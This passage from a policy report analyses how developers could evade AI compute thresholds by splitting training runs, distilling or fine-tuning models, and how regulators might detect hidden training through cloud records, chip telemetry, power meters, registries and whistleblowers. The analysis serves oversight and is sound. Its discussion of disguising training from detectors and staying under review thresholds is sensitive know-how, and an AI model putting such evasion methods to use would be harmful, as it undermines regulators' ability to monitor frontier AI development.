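Lowering the threshold far enough to cover distilled models would also cover many others. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier examples took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the generation of its training data. To cover it, California and New York would have to cut their thresholds by a factor of more than 30, which would also cover DeepSeek-V3 and every other model trained with a similar amount of compute. Pistillo and colleagues report that two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and that more than 200 had done so by the time they wrote. They warn that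 a low threshold burdens regulators as well as developers.

A regulator can sometimes change a definition instead of a number. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official would have 180 days to write criteria for which modifications are "substantial". Those criteria could help with new training methods, but they would still have to fit the bill's definition, which refers to changes in how a model is deployed.

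### A sample clause and five cases

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any bill. It combines the merger rule's focus on substance with the Digital Markets Act's power to demand information.

> (1) If one or more persons divide or transfer the training of a model in order to avoid a duty under this Act, the regulator shall disregard the arrangement and attribute all the compute used under it to them jointly.
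>
> (2) This section applies to a person acting alone, to persons who directly or indirectly control one another or share an owner, and to persons who agree to continue or combine each other's training.
>
> (3) Nobody breaches this section merely by training a smaller model, or by publishing or using research, data or model weights without an agreement described in subsection (2).
>
> (4) The regulator may require information from anyone it reasonably suspects of taking part in an arrangement described in subsection (1).

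If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the simplest case is a company that trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, pauses, and has an affiliate finish the job with another 5 × 10²⁵. Under the clause, the two runs count together as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and both companies have the duties of a developer above the threshold. Proving that the split was meant to avoid the threshold should be feasible if the original company planned the whole run, paid for both parts and took the finished model back. It would be harder if the affiliate had its own customers and its own reasons to continue the training.

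Suppose two unrelated companies agree to each train part of a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then merge the parts, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The agreement connects the two runs, and the regulator may be able to learn from the negotiations why the companies chose that division. If they rejected a simpler joint run because it would have crossed the threshold, the regulator has a good case. If each company had already trained its part for its own products, and they only later decided to merge them, the clause doesn't apply.

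Pistillo and colleagues cite a warning that developers could train several models below a threshold and combine only their outputs. The word "combine" in the clause might not cover this, because the models stay separate. Extending the clause to combined outputs would create a bigger problem, because it would also cover many ordinary products that send different questions to different models.

An intent test suits the affiliate and the two cooperating companies because both cases can involve one planned project that somebody divided. The regulator can compare what the companies did with the undivided run they would otherwise have carried out. It can't make that comparison when a developer never planned a larger run.

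The clearest example of what the clause could not reach is a student model trained on a closed model's outputs. Its developer uses the teacher's answers to save money, and would do so even if there were no threshold. The teacher's owner hasn't agreed to combine its training with anyone else's, and may be trying to stop the distillation. Even if the student's developer wrote an email welcoming the lack of paperwork, the clause would not apply, because no training run was divided. Using fraudulent accounts to access the teacher may be unlawful for other reasons, but it doesn't bring the student over the threshold.

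A small fine-tune of an open model also falls outside the clause, and in most cases it should. At the chip prices used earlier, $10,000 buys about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The person fine-tuning the model usually wants it to do a particular job, and paragraph 3 protects the use of published weights. The paragraph excludes work done under an agreement with the publisher. Without that exclusion, a company could publish a half-trained model and have a partner finish it while claiming only to use public weights.

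The clause could apply to an anonymous group abroad that divides a run among its members to escape the law, but the regulator may not know whom to ask for information or how to collect a penalty. It would also have difficulty proving purpose, since volunteers commonly divide training simply because none of them has enough chips. A law could put duties on a domestic company that hosts or sells the group's model, but only through a separate provision, because that company hasn't divided any training.

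### The cost of broader wording

Lawmakers could try to catch more cases by deleting the words "for the purpose of avoiding a duty under this Act". The regulator would then count the parts of divided training together, whatever the reason for dividing it.

| Case | Sample clause | Without the purpose test |
|---|---|---|
| An affiliate resumes a paused run | Covered if the regulator proves the purpose | Covered |
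| Two unrelated companies combine parts by agreement | Covered if the regulator proves the purpose | Covered, even if they cooperate for other reasons |
| A student learns from a closed model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Someone makes a small fine-tune of an open model | Not covered | Not covered, unless they have an agreement with the original developer |
| An anonymous group abroad divides a run | Covered on paper | Covered on paper, with less to prove |

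The change is sensible for affiliates, where it helps most. Companies with the same owner can find out how much compute each has used, so the law can add it up. This would also cover a sister company with spare chips, which passes the FTC's motive test.

The broader wording could have absurd results for unrelated parties. Suppose a startup uses a few chips for a week to fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and has a support contract with the model's developer. A regulator could treat the contract as an agreement to continue the developer's training and count all of the original compute as the startup's too. The startup would then have the duties of a frontier developer.

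Researchers and open-source developers often build on each other's models without knowing how much compute earlier contributors used or what later ones will do. If an informal exchange could count as an agreement, some might stop publishing partly trained models or discussing their plans, even if their own work was far below the threshold. Large companies can pay lawyers to assess this risk, but a university laboratory may drop the project. The possible penalties are also large. Under the FRONTIER Act's transparency rules, for instance, a developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

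Even a law with a purpose test can burden people who have done nothing else wrong. The US tax agency used the law against structuring bank transactions to seize lawfully earned cash from small businesses. In 2019 Congress limited the agency's seizures under that law to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime.

HSF Kramer admits that the line between legitimate structuring and avoidance is "necessarily imprecise", even after nearly four decades of merger cases. A purpose test for AI would start with no cases. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by answering questions in advance, as FTC staff do informally for planned mergers. A laboratory could describe a proposed collaboration and find out whether it would count as one training run before anyone paid for the chips. The regulator would need staff who understand how models are trained, and it would have to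 keep the plans confidential, or few developers would ask.

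## Whether a regulator could detect avoidance, and who would attempt it

A regulator can enforce an anti-circumvention clause only if it finds out that two pieces of training belong together. The most detailed proposal for detecting this would have cloud companies verify their customers and add up the computing used in related jobs. It could probably catch a developer who divides one run among rented data centres, but no government seems to collect the necessary records yet. Few developers have much reason to hide a run from today's laws, because the duties are light. They would have more reason if governments banned large runs or required a licence for them.

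### Adding up jobs across cloud companies

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies begin by sorting their customers' jobs. If a customer declares that a job is training, the company records it as training. Otherwise, the company checks the job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It classifies the job as training if all three exceed their limits, and as potential training if only one or two do.

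The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, since the aim is to find pieces of a larger run. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴, which would cost about $1.4 million in rented computing at the chip prices used earlier.

The system then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. For example, eight simultaneous jobs of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that exchange updates would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the total or the combined speed is too high, an official inspects the jobs.

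None of this requires the cloud company to read a customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a job doesn't help much, because a developer can add other activity to a training run but can't remove the operations that training needs.

The proposal makes several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
- These companies verify their customers' identities and keep records of each job's size, speed and data exchange.
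- They share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central regulator.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Shared reports are the hardest to arrange. Cloud companies already collect most of the data, but the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on who receives it.

The time limit matters because the system is meant to slow secret training and can't prevent it. Seferis and Fist expect a model that takes three years or more to train to be out of date when it is finished, so they would set the speed limit low enough that a frontier run below it takes at least that long.

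Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes about 2,700 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in the same time takes about 270, which a company might easily rent just to serve a popular chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable for the American threshold, but under the EU's the regulator would have to inspect many ordinary customers.

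### What the cloud proposal would miss

Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if developers can train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Cloud companies would then see little or no data moving between the jobs. Seferis and Fist doubt that this works at the frontier, where nobody has tested it. Their doubt is consistent with the earlier evidence from Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo, which both used small specialist models.

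They are less worried about low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave a lot of data to detect, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals. In Covenant-72B, for example, participants exchanged updates about every 20 minutes.

Rahman considers internet monitoring nearly useless. In his simulations, a site needs less than 40 megabits per second, well below the average American household's download speed, and encryption hides the content. The disagreement is partly about who does the monitoring. An internet provider sees only the traffic, while a cloud company also knows that the customer is running hundreds of AI chips at full speed, so data exchange is much better evidence when a cloud company records it.

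The proposal does not cover privately owned hardware. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud company to report it, and a cloud company that develops its own models would have to report on itself.

The method can also miss a training run split between separate companies, because it adds up jobs one customer at a time. If two companies each train half of a model, their totals stay separate until somebody connects them through their owners, contracts or payments. New York's disclosure statement lists a developer's main owners, but a company that believes it is below the threshold doesn't file one. Customer checks would have to record who owns and pays for each account, as well as whose name is on it. If cloud companies checked every customer, not only those with large jobs, a regulator could also investigate a group of companies whose individual jobs all look too small to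 matter.

### Registries, informants and inspections

Rahman compares the measures a government could take against developers who train on hardware outside the cloud, spread across many small, unregistered sites. He bases his ratings of these measures on judgement rather than tests.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
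| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of sites with a lot of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry records who owns each chip, every transfer and when the chip goes out of use. It works especially well against split training, which wastes compute and so needs more chips than training at one site. Servers at known places could also check roughly where future chips are by sending them messages and timing the replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

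Most chips already in use can't do this, and Rahman expects that to remain true for as long as those chips are useful. Developers can also combine old, unregistered chips with new ones. A registry started today would therefore become more reliable over the years as owners replace their old chips.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. He argues that a network of hundreds or thousands of sites needs many workers, any of whom might report it. MIRI makes the same argument about a network of tens of thousands of sites.

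This argument is convincing for the largest runs but much less so near the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman's cheapest configuration for 10²⁶ FLOP has 4,706 sites, while the one for 10²⁵ has only 34, with 16 chips each. A small, loyal team might be able to look after 34 sites.

Rahman estimates that the limit on memory would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half. The $31 million run would then need about 170 sites and cost about $46 million.

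Inspections become more useful once an informant or a purchase record has identified a site, because evidence found there may expose the rest of the network. Rahman cites as a precedent the short-notice nuclear inspections, up to 18 a year, that the United States and Russia carried out under a treaty. He also thinks investigators would easily notice private purchases of this size. That is probably true of a $3.8 billion order, but $31 million of chips is an ordinary purchase for an AI company.

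### Recognising training from chips and power

A cloud company or an inspector still has to tell training apart from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the method of adding up suspicious jobs fails if customers can disguise training.

One detector uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce about once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The detector doesn't need access to the customer's data or code, but it does need readings that haven't been falsified. A cloud company can get those from its own machines, whereas a regulator monitoring a developer's private hardware would need chips with tamper-proof reporting.

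A regulator's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single chip and separated training, AI inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Detection was weakest for disguised fine-tuning with a small adapter. An additional rule raised detection in that case to at least 98%, though only in tests on one chip. The regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

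One meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Against the strongest disguise they tried, it missed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day it caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, that disguise also forced the developer to use 93 to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. These results are promising, but all the power data came from a simulation. The meter also identifies training by a regular rhythm in power use, which some other kinds of work share.

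Even a low error rate produces many false alarms if hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. If a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs and ten of them were hidden training runs, the detector would flag most of the ten, but also about 300 other jobs by mistake. Repeated measurements can reduce the number of false alarms, as in the power study, but someone still has to investigate the jobs that remain flagged.

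Training is also legal, so recognising it is not enough. To apply a threshold, the regulator has to know how many operations the run used and which other runs contributed to the same model, and none of the three detectors measures either.

### What governments can do now

The European Commission has the strongest powers over developers. It can demand documents and information from a model's provider, evaluate the model if those aren't enough, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers let it question a company it already suspects, but the AI Act doesn't require cloud companies to report large training jobs, and it doesn't set up a chip registry.

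California and New York depend even more on what developers tell them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI companies from retaliation if they report violations or serious dangers, and this whistleblowing is the closest thing the American laws have to a way of detecting avoidance. Neither state offers informants a share of the penalty. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill to introduce such rewards, but it covers violations of chip export controls.

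According to CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), American cloud companies had no binding duty in June to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. That may have changed on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing. The rule is meant to control exports, so it may do little to help a regulator add up an American developer's training compute.

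Congress has also considered a bill, RASA, that would treat remote access to chips as an export. Cloud companies could then have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie notes that open access also has advantages for Washington, including being able to see what Chinese technology companies are doing. Strict rules could lead those customers to switch to foreign cloud companies, which would then hold their records.

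### Who would pay to avoid a disclosure duty

The European penalties are much larger than the American ones.

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

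Financially, hiding a run makes sense only if

K > S + p × F

where K is what the duty would cost the developer, S is the extra cost of splitting the run, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the fine and any other loss that follows.

If complying took twenty employees at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $12 million over the two years that Rahman allows for a run. This figure is illustrative, and much of the work may be safety testing that the developer would do anyway. Rahman's split run at the EU threshold costs $31 million, about three times as much as the same training in one place, so splitting adds about $20 million. The developer would therefore spend more on splitting than it saved on compliance, even if it had no chance of being caught.

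Splitting is much harder to justify at the American threshold. The split run needs $3.8 billion of hardware, while renting enough chips in one place to perform 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. The developer could resell the hardware later, but would still spend billions to avoid publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents.

These costs assume that the developer keeps every site below the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. No current law with a compute threshold requires such registration. A dishonest developer could therefore train in a normal data centre and not report the run, which makes S close to zero. With a 10% chance of getting caught, one $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, far below the $12 million cost of compliance. Even a developer certain to get caught would save money, unless it committed many separate violations.

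The European fine is more serious. For a company with Cursor's annualised revenue of about $2 billion, the maximum would be $60 million. At that maximum, the expected fine exceeds the assumed cost of compliance if the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

American fines therefore probably do little to deter large developers. Reputation and the risk that an employee will report them matter more, because many employees know how a leading developer trained its models, and its customers expect it to follow the law. A little-known company has less to lose, but few such companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. In California and New York, the heavier duties also don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

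Developers can also avoid the duties lawfully by training a slightly smaller model. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses a quarter less compute than one of 1.2 × 10²⁶. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the developer makes up that difference in about three months, so it has little reason to commit fraud.

### If the duty becomes a licence or a ban

Needing a licence can cost a developer much more than disclosure, because the developer may have to wait for approval. Suppose approval takes six months and the developer loses $500 million of business to competitors in that time. Splitting a run at 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid the licence would add $20 million in expenses, for a net saving of $480 million. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the fine and other losses have to exceed $960 million to deter the developer. The EU's current maximum fine reaches that amount only for companies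 with more than $32 billion in annual revenue.

A licence that applied only above 10²⁶ would still be hard to evade if the government also registered small clusters of chips. Registration would force an evading developer to split the run across many small sites, and that would cost several times the $500 million at stake. Registration would therefore matter far more than it does under a disclosure law.

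Under a ban, a developer can't make the run legal by waiting or filing paperwork, so it stands to gain the model's entire value by hiding the run. A company might still decide against it because its managers could go to prison or it could lose its chips. Governments are harder to deter. A state that considers a model vital to its security won't care much about fines, and Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as weak against states because informants abroad are hard to reach.

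Export controls give some idea of how developers respond to a strict rule. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, and some have rented computing power remotely instead, which was still lawful in May 2026, according to Carnegie. They did so because the rule denied them something valuable, which a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't do.

More people could also evade the thresholds as training becomes cheaper. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how people weigh a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. Once one developer has demonstrated the capability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper, so more people have a reason to try.

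Rahman's estimates suggest how quickly this could happen. If efficiency triples every year, a model as capable as the one from the $31 million run needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later, and Rahman prices a split run of roughly that size at $6.3 million. After another year it needs about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs around $1.6 million. Threefold progress is an extrapolation, but even at half that rate, regulators would have to lower a ban's threshold often, or an evader could eventually train an equally capable model lawfully without splitting the run.

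### Why monitoring shows little about distillation and fine-tuning

A regulator who monitored every large run perfectly would still learn little about distillation, because power readings look the same whether a student is trained on another model's answers or on any other text. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier examples took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, so Seferis and Fist's system would detect the run, but it would correctly report a total well below both the European systemic-risk threshold and the American one.

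The distillation itself took 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in the smaller example, or about $8,000 of computing. That is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Seferis and Fist would start examining jobs based on their total compute. If the limit were lowered enough to include it, the regulator would also have to examine a large amount of ordinary commercial work, and the records still wouldn't show where the training text came from.

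Evidence of distillation is more likely to come from the company that runs the teacher model, which can see suspicious accounts and unusual patterns of questions. A bill that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April 2026 would have the government identify and punish foreign groups that extract capabilities this way, according to CNAS (2026). It would do so without measuring the student's training compute. But if the teacher's weights are public, a developer can run the teacher on its own chips, and no outside company has a record of the questions.

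Small fine-tunes are even harder to find. A single server with eight H100s could perform the previous section's $10,000 fine-tune in less than a month. That is below MIRI's proposed registration limit of 16 H100s, the strictest Rahman found in the literature. A power sensor might reveal that someone was training a model on the server, but not whether they were teaching the model to answer customer complaints or removing its safeguards.

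Seferis and Fist recognise this limit for open-weight models, whose safeguards others can remove cheaply. They write that removing the safeguards should ideally cost about as much as training the model. They cite early research towards that goal but say it is still unproven on frontier models.

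## Whether triggers based on the developer or on capability are harder to avoid

A law could set its trigger by a developer's size or its models' capabilities instead of by training compute. A size test based on spending works well against a large company that splits its training or distils its own models, but it misses small companies that build on other people's work. A capability test could in principle cover a dangerous model however its developer made it, but someone has to test the model first, and the regulator may not know it exists.

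### Revenue tests in current law

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act apply their heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York normally also requires these developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

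Revenue is hard to manipulate, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. But a revenue test can take effect late. New York uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 doesn't take on the heavier duties until January 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, adds a spending test. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An independent organisation with a federal licence must also assess how well a very large developer manages its risks. All figures include affiliates. The 36-month period moves forward every month, so a fast-growing company can become covered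 partway through a calendar year.

The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation regardless of how the company accounts for it, so the company can't lower its total by spreading a cost over many years. One drawback is that paying for safety tests brings a developer closer to the threshold.

All these revenue and spending tests apply only to developers that have already crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $126 million. A company could train ten such models for $1.26 billion, earn billions from them, and have no duties under either state law or the bill. The tests therefore reduce the number of developers above the compute threshold that have the heavier duties, but do not stop developers from avoiding the threshold through split runs, distillation or fine-tuning.

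*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers of any revenue if they have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test excludes few developers that do a 10²⁶ FLOP run today, because one run costs about $140 million in rented chips. If rental prices halved, a developer could do one such run every year for about $70 million without being covered.

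### A trigger based on spending alone

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to regulate companies instead of models, drafted a sample trigger with no compute threshold. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Work counts if its goal is to develop models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks with roughly human adaptability or better.

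A company might get below a spending threshold by dividing its budget among several companies, though not by dividing a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat connected companies as a single employer, and banking law has tests for whether companies are under common control. They expect such methods to work especially well in AI because so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious.

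That argument is persuasive for a well-known company that suddenly sets up five research subsidiaries. It is less persuasive if an outside investor supplies chips far below the market price or trains part of the model at its own expense. The sample trigger counts only what the developer has spent, so lawmakers would need to add a rule that counts such help at market prices.

Companies could also argue about which costs count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out large parts of their work if the rules counted only the final training process and excluded repeated computations and abandoned versions. The sample trigger is broad enough to include failed experiments because it covers "any activity intended to develop or train" an advanced model. But a company that sells a programming assistant could still claim that its model isn't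 meant for a wide range of tasks.

*Practical Principles* supports counting teacher models used for distillation but would exclude openly available resources. The exclusion is reasonable, since the developer hasn't paid for those resources. It also means that someone who modifies an open-weight model doesn't have to count the original training, which used the most compute.

Distillation and fine-tuning reduce spending as well as compute. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier examples costs about $4 million to train, so a company could train 250 of them a year before reaching $1 billion. Cursor's own share of the training compute for Composer 2.5 would cost about $45 million, based on the earlier estimates. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, but an independent company could probably do similar work for far less than $1 billion.

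Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Lawmakers could write a separate rule for smaller developers if there were only a manageable number of them. Otherwise, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer". They write that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

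### Who stays outside

The table compares the heavier duties for four imaginary developers:

- The start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $2 billion in the past year, but has no revenue.
- The established company earns $2 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI, but has never trained a model with more than 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- The small group fine-tunes an open-weight model for $10,000.
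- The foreign laboratory spends $300 million a year, and its largest model took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Developer | California and New York | FRONTIER Act as introduced | ARI's blueprint | Spending above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up without revenue | Outside | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Established company | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered |
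| Small group | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Foreign laboratory | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

California and New York still require the start-up to produce a transparency report when it releases the model and to report serious incidents. But it doesn't need a safety framework while its revenue is very low, even if its own staff already use a dangerous model. ARI says there is already evidence that models used internally can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. This is a good reason to leave out the revenue test.

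The foreign laboratory falls outside these rules because it is too small and uses too little compute. Being based abroad would not exempt it, since New York's law applies to developers who make their models available in the state, and the federal bill counts money spent in foreign commerce. If the laboratory belonged to a large group such as Alibaba, the affiliate rules would add the group's revenue to its own, but not the group's compute. A spending test would be harder to apply abroad, because an American regulator would have trouble checking the accounts and the same research costs fewer dollars in a country with lower salaries.

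### The Commission's power to designate a model

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The Commission decides this through an overall assessment of criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

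Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of compute, which the European Commission can also infer from estimated cost. These criteria describe how a developer made the model, while others concern the number of users and what the model can do. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Considering autonomy and tool use could help regulators catch improvements that a compute count misses.

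The Commission's power to designate models might suit a model like DeepSeek's R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the compute. R1 came out before the EU's duties applied. If a similar model appeared now and matched the best models above the threshold, the Commission could designate it without finding out how much of its ability came from distillation. The Commission could also designate the last model in a chain of modifications, although the rules on modified models might not make clear who has to carry out the duties.

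The power applies only to general-purpose models, so a small model with a single dangerous skill may fall outside it. A Commission text reproduced by PPC Land (2025) also describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer of a student model that equals last year's best model could therefore argue that it is not among the most advanced, even though it may be just as dangerous as that model was.

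The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any designation under Annex XIII. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, to safety and security questions it had sent in late August. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and its questions don't imply that they broke the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first enforcement test of the Act's rules concerns incidents at AI laboratories. That is a different problem from finding a capable model that nobody has registered.

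### What a capability test can show

A test can show that a model has an ability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a simulated cyberattack. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 10%, and it takes about 300 attempts to reach 95%. A regulator who stopped after ten would probably conclude that the model can't carry out the attack, while an attacker could keep trying. Better tools or further training could also raise the success rate after the test.

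Testing also comes late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and think that some may be impossible to determine until training is over. A regulator can still act before a company releases a closed model, but a failed test comes too late once the developer has published the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a trigger based on test results gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. They consider this especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Lawmakers could make testing compulsory, but they would then need another way to decide who must test. Compute and spending are the obvious candidates, and both miss cheaply made models. ARI would start with its compute and spending criteria and have the regulator adopt a capability-based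 definition once one is workable, with technical help from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

Developers could also divide capabilities between models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a powerful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but someone who used them together would have both the agent and the knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are necessarily safer than one large model. A regulator could test the combinations a company sells, but not every combination users might put together.

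### How a regulator would find an unregistered model

Under the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified it about, but only after it "becomes aware" of the model. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission now has a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Act allows the panel to alert the Commission to a model it suspects of meeting the conditions for systemic risk.

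These arrangements should work fairly well for models that many people use. Officials can also download an open-weight model and test it themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GLM-5.2. They can't test every fine-tuned version, so they would have to choose the most popular or the highest-scoring ones. Someone who fine-tunes a model privately may go unnoticed until a colleague reports them or the model causes harm. A capability trigger therefore works best against distilled or modified models that developers publish or sell.

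### Capability triggers in American policy

The clearest American example from 2026 is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It requires officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The definition includes neither compute nor the developer's size, so on paper it could cover a distilled or modified model.

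IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out that the order doesn't specify which factors determine whether a model is covered. The order also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can lawfully avoid review by not coming forward, and the order rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence. The government finished the details in August but kept them confidential, and companies don't have to say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that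 the reviews would cover only top-tier models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, they would miss most of the models this report is concerned with.

In practice, large developers may have less choice than the order suggests. De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. She notes that while the government was developing the process, it shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days through an export-control order. Such pressure works on a company with customers and offices in the United States, but much less well on an anonymous group that has already published its model.

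Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do badly on the exact test, but it also leaves honest developers unsure whether the rules apply to them. De Mooy suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simple compute or capability threshold, so developers know when to expect a review. She compares this to export controls on encryption, which have used published key lengths. Her proposal would make the process fairer, but developers would also know what to stay below. If the threshold used compute, distilled and fine-tuned models could again escape review.

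Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a different capability threshold, based on how far AI systems have automated AI research. If governments decided to slow development, they would specify the level of automation likely to pose severe risks. Beyond that level, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Such a threshold could apply to a leading laboratory however it divided its training runs, but it would do little about someone who uses an open-weight model for cyberattacks and does no AI research.
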